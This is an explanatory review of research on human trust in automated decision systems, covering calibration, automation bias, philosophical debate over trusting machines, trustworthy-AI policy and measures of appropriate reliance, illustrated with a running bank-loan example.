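# Trust in automated decisions: how it is built, calibrated and lost, and what governance can do

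## Trust, reliance and calibration: the terms explained

Automated decision systems are computer programs that recommend or make decisions about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, which patients a hospital examines first, or how much benefit a welfare office pays. Research on trust in these systems grew out of the study of pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that this research has dealt with two opposite failures since the 1980s: people follow a machine that is wrong, or ignore one that is right. Much of the confusion in the field arises because researchers have used the word "trust" for a belief, a feeling, an intention and an act.

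A loan decision helps to distinguish these terms. A bank's model processes an applicant's income, credit history and loan purpose, and recommends that the loan officer refuse the loan. In the version that *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes, the officer reviews the recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and makes the final decision to accept or override it.

The model's trustworthiness is how often it is right about applicants like this one and how fairly it treats different groups, whether or not anybody knows this. Its perceived trustworthiness is the officer's impression of these properties, formed from past cases and colleagues' talk. Trust is an attitude. The officer is willing to be vulnerable to what the model does, expecting it to serve the officer's goals. Reliance is a behaviour. The officer either acts on the recommendation or does not.

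Each of these can change without the others. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that engineers can program a system to be safe and reliable but cannot program trust, because people infer trustworthiness from limited cues. They also cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. In a preprint they cite, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgments about as much on the advice of either. A high rate of use is weak evidence of trust. Our loan officer might accept the refusal only because forty files are waiting, or because the bank requires a written justification for every override. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists convenience, organisational mandates and the lack of alternatives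 among the reasons people use a technology without necessarily trusting it.

### Two models of what trust rests on

The most influential definition of trust comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will perform an action important to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. The last condition matters because an officer who recalculated every score by hand would have little need for trust.

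In Mayer and colleagues' account, trust carries risk only when people act on it. People compare their trust with the risk they perceive and act when the trust is greater. An officer with the same trust in a lending model may therefore accept its decision on a small overdraft but review the whole file for a mortgage. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation, since fear of a powerful manager can be enough to make people cooperate, and from predictability. A manager who always punishes employees for reporting bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that manager enough to risk reporting any.

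On this account, ability, benevolence and integrity make a party seem worthy of trust. Ability depends on the domain, so a good analyst may be a poor negotiator. The question "Do you trust them?" is therefore considered incomplete until one adds "to do what?"

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied these ideas to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can properly be an object of trust at all.) Lee and See replace the three human qualities with performance, process and purpose.

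| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | The matching question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | How often has it been right about applicants like this one? |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Which facts drive the score, and are they acceptable grounds for a refusal? |
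| Benevolence: wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from profit | Purpose: why designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did the designers build it for this kind of loan, and for whose benefit? |

The match is loosest in the last row, because benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and software has none. The designer's intent has to stand in for it, and the designer of a credit model may well have intended to protect the bank from bad debts. That intent can satisfy the officer but gives the applicant no particular reason to trust the model.

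The distinction also matters for how trust is lost. Lee and See report that, in research on personal relationships and organisations, trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, and trust that includes an understanding of the other party's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. If the same holds for machines, an officer who trusts the model only because it has been right so far has little reason to keep trusting it after its first conspicuous mistake.

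The two definitions are not quite the same. Lee and See describe a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. They define trust as an attitude and count the willingness in the 1995 definition as an intention, one step closer to behaviour. They separate trust from behaviour because workload, lack of time and the operator's self-confidence also affect what people do. A researcher who calls the behaviour itself "trust" cannot distinguish the effect of trust from these other influences. Researchers have not agreed on one vocabulary, however. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of "appropriate trust", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "actual trust" for something close to what most authors call trustworthiness.

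### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Researchers still use Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) terms for the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits.

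In decisions about people, over-reliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Over-trust and under-trust are the attitudes that correspond to these behaviors.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because the event being detected is rare. Suppose that one loan application in a thousand is fraudulent, and that an alarm catches every fraud but also goes off for one per cent of honest applications. Officers will then see about ten false alarms for every true one. They will learn to dismiss the alarms, which is usually right but means they miss the real fraud. The fault lies with whoever set the alarm threshold without considering how rare fraud is. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effects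 on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever the machine does not do. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong suggestion without checking it or despite contrary information. For example, a loan officer refuses a loan although a payslip in the file shows that the model used an outdated income. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, such as when the officer approves another application without noticing a forged document.

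The psychologist Linda Skitka tested for both in an experiment she describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a simulated flight task, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

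The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, so removing the aid would have made things worse. Asked afterwards, they put its reliability at roughly 81 or 82 per cent, when it was 94 per cent. They underrated the aid and over-relied on it in the same session, so too much trust can hardly explain the over-reliance. The demands of the joystick task and the effort of checking may have contributed, though the experiment did not isolate them. Loan officers, unlike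 these students, answer for their decisions and have more than a few seconds for each.

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are general leanings against and for automated advice. Aversion means preferring human judgment to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Appreciation means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm.

### The operator, the affected person and the public

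The discussion so far has treated the operator, who receives the system's output and acts on it, as the person who trusts, and most research does the same. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that the literature on human oversight (arrangements that let a person monitor, override or stop a system) usually centres on the operator. It argues that when the decision concerns somebody else, more is at stake than the operator's good judgment.

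The affected person, here the applicant, did not choose the model and may not know that it exists. In the terms of the 1995 definition, the applicant is vulnerable, but not willingly. Accepting the refusal does not prove trust either, since Mayer and colleagues name a lack of alternatives as one reason why people cooperate with those they distrust.

Most members of the public, including depositors, voters and future applicants, will never see the model's output, so they have to judge the institutions around it. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they have assessed any one engineer. They also cite evidence that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on whether they find it supportive and just. A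 bank could therefore make its model more accurate without gaining public trust if people think it treats customers unfairly.

In the loan case, the three attitudes can easily differ. The officer has seen two thousand recommendations, few of them bad, and trusts the model because of its performance. The applicant, who changed jobs two months ago, has seen one decision without reasons and distrusts both the process and the purpose. Both may be right if the model is accurate on average but poor for people who have just changed jobs. The public may be at ease because a regulator supervises the bank, or alarmed by news about a different lender. People are also less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it, according to research that Everett and colleagues review. A survey that reports "trust in AI" as one figure, or a trial that measures only the operator's attitude,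 leaves out these differences.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the trustworthiness of the system. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution means that large differences in a system's capability should produce large differences in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole. A well-calibrated officer would trust the model more for salaried applicants than for the newly self-employed, if it is more accurate for them, and less after a recession made its training data obsolete.

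The amount of trust is the wrong target, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and two officers each override it ten times. The first picks the ten cases at random and on average overturns nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, which leaves 82 correct decisions. The second is good at spotting the model's errors, overturns eight wrong recommendations and two correct ones, and ends with 96. Both relied on the model equally often, but only the second showed appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. A campaign to raise trust could lead both officers to accept every recommendation. Each would then make 90 correct decisions, eight more than before for the first officer and six fewer for the second.

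Trust must also match trustworthiness for the right reason. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows the view that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An officer who trusts a good model because of its attractive interface would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. Similarly, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that people will either blindly accept or entirely reject even a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it. *CRiDiT* (2026) notes that the remedies developed since 1997 have mostly addressed one side of the problem, disuse, which means relying on a system too little.

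Trust can be perfectly calibrated without making the applicants any better off, as when a model is bad and everyone rightly distrusts it. Everett and colleagues therefore hold that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it. They add that even well-founded trust does not settle whether a society wants machines to do a given task, such as teaching and grading students.

The bank therefore needs to improve both the model and the officer's judgment. Socio-technical governance addresses both by applying rules, institutions and technical checks to the system together with the people who use it. A technical check might test the model on recent applicants. A rule might require officers to record their own view before they see the recommendation, and an institution outside the bank might hear appeals from applicants the bank has refused. *Data Governance for Generative and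 Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of organisational design first and interface design second. Overseers need to know that they may override the system, and their training needs to include cases where it is known to be wrong. When they make a decision, they need information about the system's confidence and limits, and they need to be free from career penalties if an override slows the work down. Any of these conditions can fail even if the model does not change.

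These questions require different kinds of evidence. Conceptual argument can clarify what it would mean to trust a machine, and formal measurement can establish whether reliance was appropriate in a given set of decisions. Controlled experiments can show whether a particular change, such as adding an explanation, alters what people do. Researchers need field studies to find out what operators do with real cases under real workloads. Surveys record what people say they trust, and public inquiries can reconstruct how an institution came to rely on a faulty system and who was harmed as a result.

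## Can a machine be trusted, or only the people behind it?

Under Lee and See's definition, a loan officer can trust a lending model much as they would trust a colleague, to help achieve the officer's goals. Many philosophers consider this a category mistake, because they think a model is not the kind of thing that can be trusted. *Caveat usor* (2023) contrasts these philosophers with "trust enthusiasts", who hold that people can and should trust AI once engineers have made it trustworthy. If the philosophers are right, the bank and its customers can depend on the model but can trust only the people who built it, chose it and supervise it.

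### The argument from betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in 1986. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past the door every day at five to noon and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague fails to appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, the lecturer could feel betrayed. For Baier, the possibility of betrayal is the sign of trust, and people can rely on objects but not trust them.

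Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this reasoning to AI. People who trust somebody have confidence in them, believe them competent and are vulnerable to what they do. AI can meet all of these conditions. But trust also requires that betrayal be possible and that the trusted party have the right kind of motive, either goodwill towards the person or a commitment to what it ought to do. In Ryan's view AI has neither, because it feels nothing when somebody counts on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. What remains is a prediction that the system will perform, which Ryan calls reliance. (This is a broader use of the word than the behavioural one, since it covers the expectation as well as the act.)

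Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter to explain why a confident prediction is not enough for trust. A sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour accurately, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly concludes that medical AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and raises the concern that patients may have to depend on them anyway.

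The premise about goodwill is the weakest part of the argument. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill, and Nguyen reports that most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on it. Karen Jones holds instead that trustworthy people treat being counted on as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley holds that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. Neither view obviously requires warm feelings, so the objector has to show not only that AI has no emotions but also that it cannot make commitments or respond to reasons.

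That is easy to show for a credit score and harder for a chatbot that makes promises in ordinary language. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Ryan's point about responsibility still applies to more capable systems, however. Ryan argues that if a software fault causes a self-driving car to crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying the car made its own decisions. Similarly, a chatbot can produce an apology for a broken promise, but someone else has to pay the compensation.

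### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen disputes the premise that only agents can betray us. People speak of betrayal by the ground after an earthquake, by a climbing rope or by their own failing memory. On Nguyen's account, to trust something to do its job is to have an unquestioning attitude that it will. This attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a further disposition to deflect doubts about it, though strong evidence can still overcome both.

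A car accident shows how this kind of trust differs from reliance. After another driver swerved across a country highway and hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen still depended on other drivers and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer drive without worrying about them.

Nguyen attributes the feeling of betrayal to how closely people have built a thing into their own thinking and action. A collapsed bookshelf is annoying, but people react more sharply when steering or memory fails. A payroll clerk who breaks a commitment makes people angry but seldom leaves them feeling betrayed, which suggests that broken commitments don't fully explain the feeling, even between people.

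Nguyen argues that even if betrayal by the ground is a metaphor, the metaphor needs explaining, because people rely on the ground as much after an earthquake as before it and so must have lost something other than reliance. This is persuasive, but it does not refute all of Ryan's claim, since Nguyen does not hold that objects deserve moral criticism and offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the form between agents. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) goes further and describes trust as a basic stance towards people, objects and surroundings that comes before any justified belief. Ryan may therefore be right about trust that carries moral claims but wrong that no other kind exists.

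The unquestioning attitude is also dangerous in a loan office. An officer who trusts the model in this way has stopped checking it, which allows automation bias. The human oversight that EU law requires for high-risk systems depends on someone who keeps checking. Nguyen defends the attitude on the grounds that people with limited attention cannot question everything, but they can still choose the wrong things to stop questioning.

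### What people take machines to be

Everett and colleagues separate the conceptual question of whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from the psychological question of whether people treat it as if it could. The evidence suggests that people do. They apply social rules to computers, and in one preprint participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural sentence but did not accept the same claim about the moon or the number five.

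This result is evidence against the claim that the phrase is nonsense, since ordinary speakers understand it. It does not show that AI has the good intentions participants thought it could have. It also does not decide between Nguyen and the traditional view. Hardly anyone worries that the moon or the number five will let them down, so a climbing rope would be a better comparison.

People's beliefs about machine minds also depend on how the machines are presented. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants watched a short video about language models, or no video, and then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities. Those whose video presented the models as companions attributed more developed cognitive and emotional capacities to them than the other participants did. Videos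 that presented the models as machines or tools changed attitudes but not these beliefs. If one short video can change what people believe about the models, popular opinion is poor evidence of what the models are like.

Everett and colleagues also distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a system that isn't a moral agent, as long as they judge it in moral terms. The two kinds of trust can diverge. People strongly distrust autonomous weapons, even though these could be more efficient than soldiers, largely because they consider the weapons less moral. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones.

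Many questionnaires blur this distinction. A widely used scale of trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity", without separate subscales for them. Someone who thinks the lending model is accurate but unfair could therefore get the same score as someone who thinks it is fair but inaccurate.

The category-mistake objection hardly affects performance trust, which Ryan accepts but calls reliance. It has more force against moral trust. If an applicant says the lending model has integrity, any truth in the claim is about the people who chose the model's data and purpose.

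### Trust in a stated contract

Computer scientists have proposed a definition of trust that does not require goodwill. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) argues that people always trust an AI system with respect to a contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system is supposed to do. The contract might be to predict defaults accurately, to keep data private or not to discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to its actions, which requires them to perceive some risk.

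Even "I trust the model to be correct" needs a more exact contract. Suppose two lending models are each right in half of all cases, but one guesses at random while the other is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the rest. An officer who knows the second model's pattern can sensibly trust it for salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong.

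On one definition, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Formally, this means that changing the model's ability to do what it is trusted to do would, at least in theory, change the person's trust. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good models and attractive interfaces, so it can be hard to tell which of the two led an officer to trust a system.

A bank could test this with old loan files whose outcomes it knows. It would prepare a good model and a deliberately worsened one, show each through a polished screen and a plain one, and assign officers at random to the four combinations. After enough cases with feedback, the officers would rate their trust from 0 to 100. Suppose the average is 80 with the polished screen and 55 with the plain one, but officers trust the good model only two points more than the bad one. Their trust then depends almost entirely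 on the screen, and most of it is unwarranted. If the gap were instead 25 points between the models and two between the screens, most of it would be warranted.

The test has to match the contract, because lowering the model's accuracy tests trust in its accuracy but gives little evidence about trust in its fairness. Officers also need a chance to notice the change, since a null result after ten files may only mean that they had too little evidence. And something must be at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They also cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

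As Mehrotra and colleagues note, appropriate trust need not be warranted. An officer who trusts a good model because of its screen has the right amount of trust by luck. Philosophers also use "warranted" more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. If Ryan is right, trust in a machine could pass the causal test and still not be plausible, because the conditions for trust do not exist.

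Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust arises when users understand how a system reasons and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of the system's behaviour, such as its record in use, its results on test cases or an expert's opinion. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that understanding the reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. It proposes scoring each contract by the subjective likelihood that the model will keep it, given the available evidence about the model's behaviour. The loan applicant has seen one unexplained refusal and has almost no basis for either kind of trust except somebody else's word.

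### Who vouches for the system

Ryan would direct the applicant's trust towards people and organisations. eBay users rely on the site's algorithms to show them related products, but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Schneier warns in *AI and Trust* that people will confuse the trust they place in friends with the trust that lets strangers live together, and will treat AI services as friends. He argues that the corporations that control those services will take advantage of the confusion.

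Trusting the makers is not enough, though. Nguyen observes that the people who build machine-learning systems often do not understand their inner workings. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope also needs to know what has happened to that rope, however good the manufacturer's intentions. Similarly, a bank may fully trust the company that sold it a lending model and still doubt whether the model works after a recession.

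Most people can assess neither an AI model nor its makers. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that research on trust in AI had focused on people who knowingly use a particular system and neglected everyone else. In their account, public trust depends on authorities that make rules for AI, inspect systems and visibly enforce the rules. Documentation matters mainly because outside auditors can examine it, and the public does not need to read it. If they are right, public distrust is a response to weak regulation, and campaigns to explain the technology will do little to reduce it.

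People may trust an authority that does not deserve it. The causal test that Jacovi and colleagues devised for users' trust in models also helps here. If the public trusts a lending model because a regulator approved it, that trust is warranted only if the regulator would withdraw its approval when the model got worse, since approval from a regulator that approves everything gives the public no information.

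Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) suggests how to build authorities that pass such a test. Democracies do not assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit terms of office and let courts review decisions. Laux would design AI oversight in the same way. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, share decision-making with others and answer to courts. People could then reasonably trust the arrangement without believing in the virtue of any particular overseer, because it is designed to catch overseers when they fail.

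Checks need not be perfect if they fail independently. This is the best reply to the objection that every checker needs another checker. Suppose a loan officer misses 40 of every 100 wrongful refusals by the model, and a reviewer misses 40 per cent of those. Only 16 would then go unnoticed. But if both look at the same score and share a blind spot, the reviewer may miss all 40, in which case the second check provides only reassurance.

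Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, sets the philosophical dispute aside and asks whether a system's performance, institutional safeguards and social consequences justify relying on it. Irlenbusch adds that resistance to AI is not always irrational, since it may express a principle such as respect for human dignity. An applicant may therefore want a person to hear the case without doubting the model's accuracy.

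### "Trustworthy AI" as a policy slogan

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to Ryan, the group called for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the organisations behind it and the wider system around it. The phrase "trustworthy AI" spread widely and attracted several criticisms.

One is ethics-washing, or signalling moral responsibility while avoiding real commitments. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the group, made this charge in 2019. Everett and colleagues quote the description of such guidelines as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", and warn that developers could misuse certificates for trustworthy AI in the same way. Kara takes up a related complaint by Reinhardt (2022), that "trustworthiness" is used to cover so many good intentions that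 it means very little. Defenders can reply that the EU has since passed a binding law, the AI Act, and that companies can abuse any approving label. Ryan's preferred term, "reliable AI", would be just as easy to use in marketing, and it leaves out fairness.

Another criticism is that the phrase shifts responsibility from makers to machines. Lewis, Marsh and Pitt complain that companies present their systems as both trustworthy and beyond their makers' control, then blame the public for its distrust. Everett and colleagues cite some evidence that machines can weaken people's sense of responsibility. In a simulated drone-strike task, people felt less responsible for their decisions when AI assisted them. However, the experiment tested the effect of AI assistance, not the effect of calling a system trustworthy.

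The best reply is to define the term so that it refers back to the makers. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. *Keep Trusting* would use "trustworthy AI" for the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use a system. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, treats the question as conceptual engineering, the study of which concepts people ought to use. On this view, extending the term to machines is a choice with consequences, and a definition that hides who is responsible is a bad one, even if it sounds natural.

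Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. For example, regulators may accept a lending model that wrongly refuses two per cent of applicants because its benefits outweigh the harm. If most of those errors fall on people who have recently changed jobs, they have good reason not to trust the model, even if the overall risk is acceptable. A defender of the Act can answer that a regulator has to draw a line somewhere, and that it can enforce a limit on risk but cannot order people to trust. This is a good argument for regulating risk, but it does not justify telling the public that every system within the limit deserves their trust.

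### Decisions with no known right answer

All these accounts assume that well-placed trust helps people make better decisions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol, challenges this assumption and argues that a focus on trust gets in the way of alignment. Benk and Sokol use "alignment" to mean a process in which people and AI work out goals and uncertainties together.

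They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool was right about the distance and the hiker was right to believe it, but nobody had asked whether distance was what mattered, or whether it would be better to wait or turn back.

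Benk and Sokol call a problem "small-world" when people know the options, the possible outcomes and the goals. Calibrated trust suits such problems because somebody can check whether the AI was correct. In "large-world" problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, and the AI may change what its users want, which shifts the standard for judging it. Accepting a recommendation is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can also follow a rule, take small steps or reconsider their goals, and Benk and Sokol want AI to help with those choices as well.

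Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration needs more than better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) define appropriate reliance with statistical decision theory, which Benk and Sokol say works only once the problem is settled and everyone knows the value of each outcome. They also admit that judging a decision by its process may force them to call the hiker's choice a success, which would strike most people as absurd.

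The contractual account offers a better reply. The hiker's tool had a contract to find the shorter path, and it did. Warranted trust in its distances gave the hiker no reason to trust it about shelter or safety. So calibrated trust is still useful for the parts of a large-world decision that somebody can check, but it cannot determine which contract matters. An officer who knows exactly how far to trust the model's forecasts of default still has to decide how much risk the bank should take on a customer who has just become self-employed.

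## How appropriate reliance is measured

Appropriate reliance is easiest to measure when someone can later find out the right answer, such as whether a customer repaid a loan. Even then, a loan officer who agrees with a correct recommendation may have followed it or reached the same conclusion independently, so most experiments record what people would have decided without the AI as well as their final decisions.

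### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard design comes from research on human advisers. Participants answer a question, receive advice, and then keep or change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experimental papers, 20 of which used a sequence like this.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

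Suppose a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent, sees a model's estimate of 30 per cent, and settles on 15. The weight of advice is the officer's shift divided by the initial gap between the two estimates, which is 5/20, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it fully. Because the formula does not include the actual risk, it cannot show whether the officer relied on the model appropriately. A weight of 0.25 is too low if the model's estimate was accurate and too high if the officer's initial estimate was.

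For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measures are the agreement rate (how often the final answer matches the advice) and the switching rate (how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice). Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that compare a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because researchers cannot tell from the final answer whether the person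 relied on the AI.

### A hundred loan decisions

Suppose an officer must either grant or refuse each of 100 applications. After deciding, the officer sees a model's recommendation to grant or refuse each one and may change any of the decisions.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Officer switches to the model's answer | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | – | 56 |
| Only the officer | 14 | 7 | 7 |
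| Only the model | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 6 | – | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 19 | 75 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/24 and relative self-reliance is 7/14, so both are 50 per cent. The officer alone would have made 70 correct decisions and the model alone 80. Someone who always chose correctly between the two would have made 94. The officer made 75 with the model's help, which is augmentation (better than the person alone) but not synergy (better than either alone).

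The officer's final decisions match the model's in 81 cases. As with the two officers who each overrode a model ten times, this rate alone cannot show whether reliance was calibrated. The officer could have made anywhere from 61 to 89 correct decisions, depending on which 19 cases they switched in.

The relative measures are more informative, but only when read together. This officer gave up half of the correct first answers and half of the wrong ones, which is about what tossing a coin at every disagreement would produce. In general, when the two measures add up to 100 per cent, the person switches to wrong advice as readily as to right advice.

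Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Participants who received advice without explanations switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice 30 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance), and kept a correct first answer against wrong advice 72 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure to mean that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants abandoned the other 28 per cent of their correct answers, almost the same rate at which they switched to correct advice. They were reluctant to switch, and hardly more willing when the advice was right. A second group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI, switched to right advice 39 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 31 per cent of the time. The gap was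 wider, but the advice still did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

### What questionnaires add and miss

Researchers often ask participants how much they trust the system, how confident they are and how useful they find the advice. The answers can help where behaviour is uninformative. In 62 of the 100 loan cases, the officer and the model agreed from the start, so researchers would have to ask the officer to find out whether the model's agreement made them more confident.

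However, questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although relative AI reliance was nine points higher with explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less.

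A trust score also has to be compared with the system's ability. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on calibrating trust and excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but did not relate it to the system's ability. Even in the papers it included, the way researchers measured calibration often limited what the results could show.

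### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

Researchers often measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people end up agreeing with. By this measure, the loan officer over-relied on 13 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations, although in six of those cases the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The officer under-relied on only 12 of the model's 80 correct recommendations. The officer made 75 correct decisions and the model alone would have made 80, which suggests that the officer should rely on the model more, even though the over-reliance rate seems to call for relying on it less.

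Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that this contradiction is common in published studies. To resolve it, they separate how often people follow the AI from how well people choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. For the officer, this is 19/38, or 50 per cent. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two answers.

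If the application files always contain enough information to show who is right, the ideal decision-maker makes 94 correct decisions, following the model in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. The officer therefore relies on the model too little. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model exactly 19 times, as the officer did, would pick 19 of the 24 cases where it was right and make 89 correct decisions. The officer's shortfall of 19 then has two parts:

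- reliance loss, from following the model at the wrong rate: 94 − 89 = 5
- discrimination loss, from failing to tell good advice from bad: 89 − 75 = 14

(To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that collaboration could add to the better of the two working alone, here 94 − 80 = 14.)

The result depends on the information in the files. If they contain no clue about whether the officer or the model is right, the best policy is to follow the model every time, which gives 80 correct decisions. Anyone limited to 19 switches would have to choose them at random and would average 75. The officer's shortfall is now only five, and all of it is reliance loss. The officer behaved identically in both versions, but better judgment would help in the first version, while following the model more often would help in the second. Real files usually fall between these two versions,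 so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for the ideal. The upper bound treats each case's outcome as fully predictable from its details, and the lower bound groups similar cases together.

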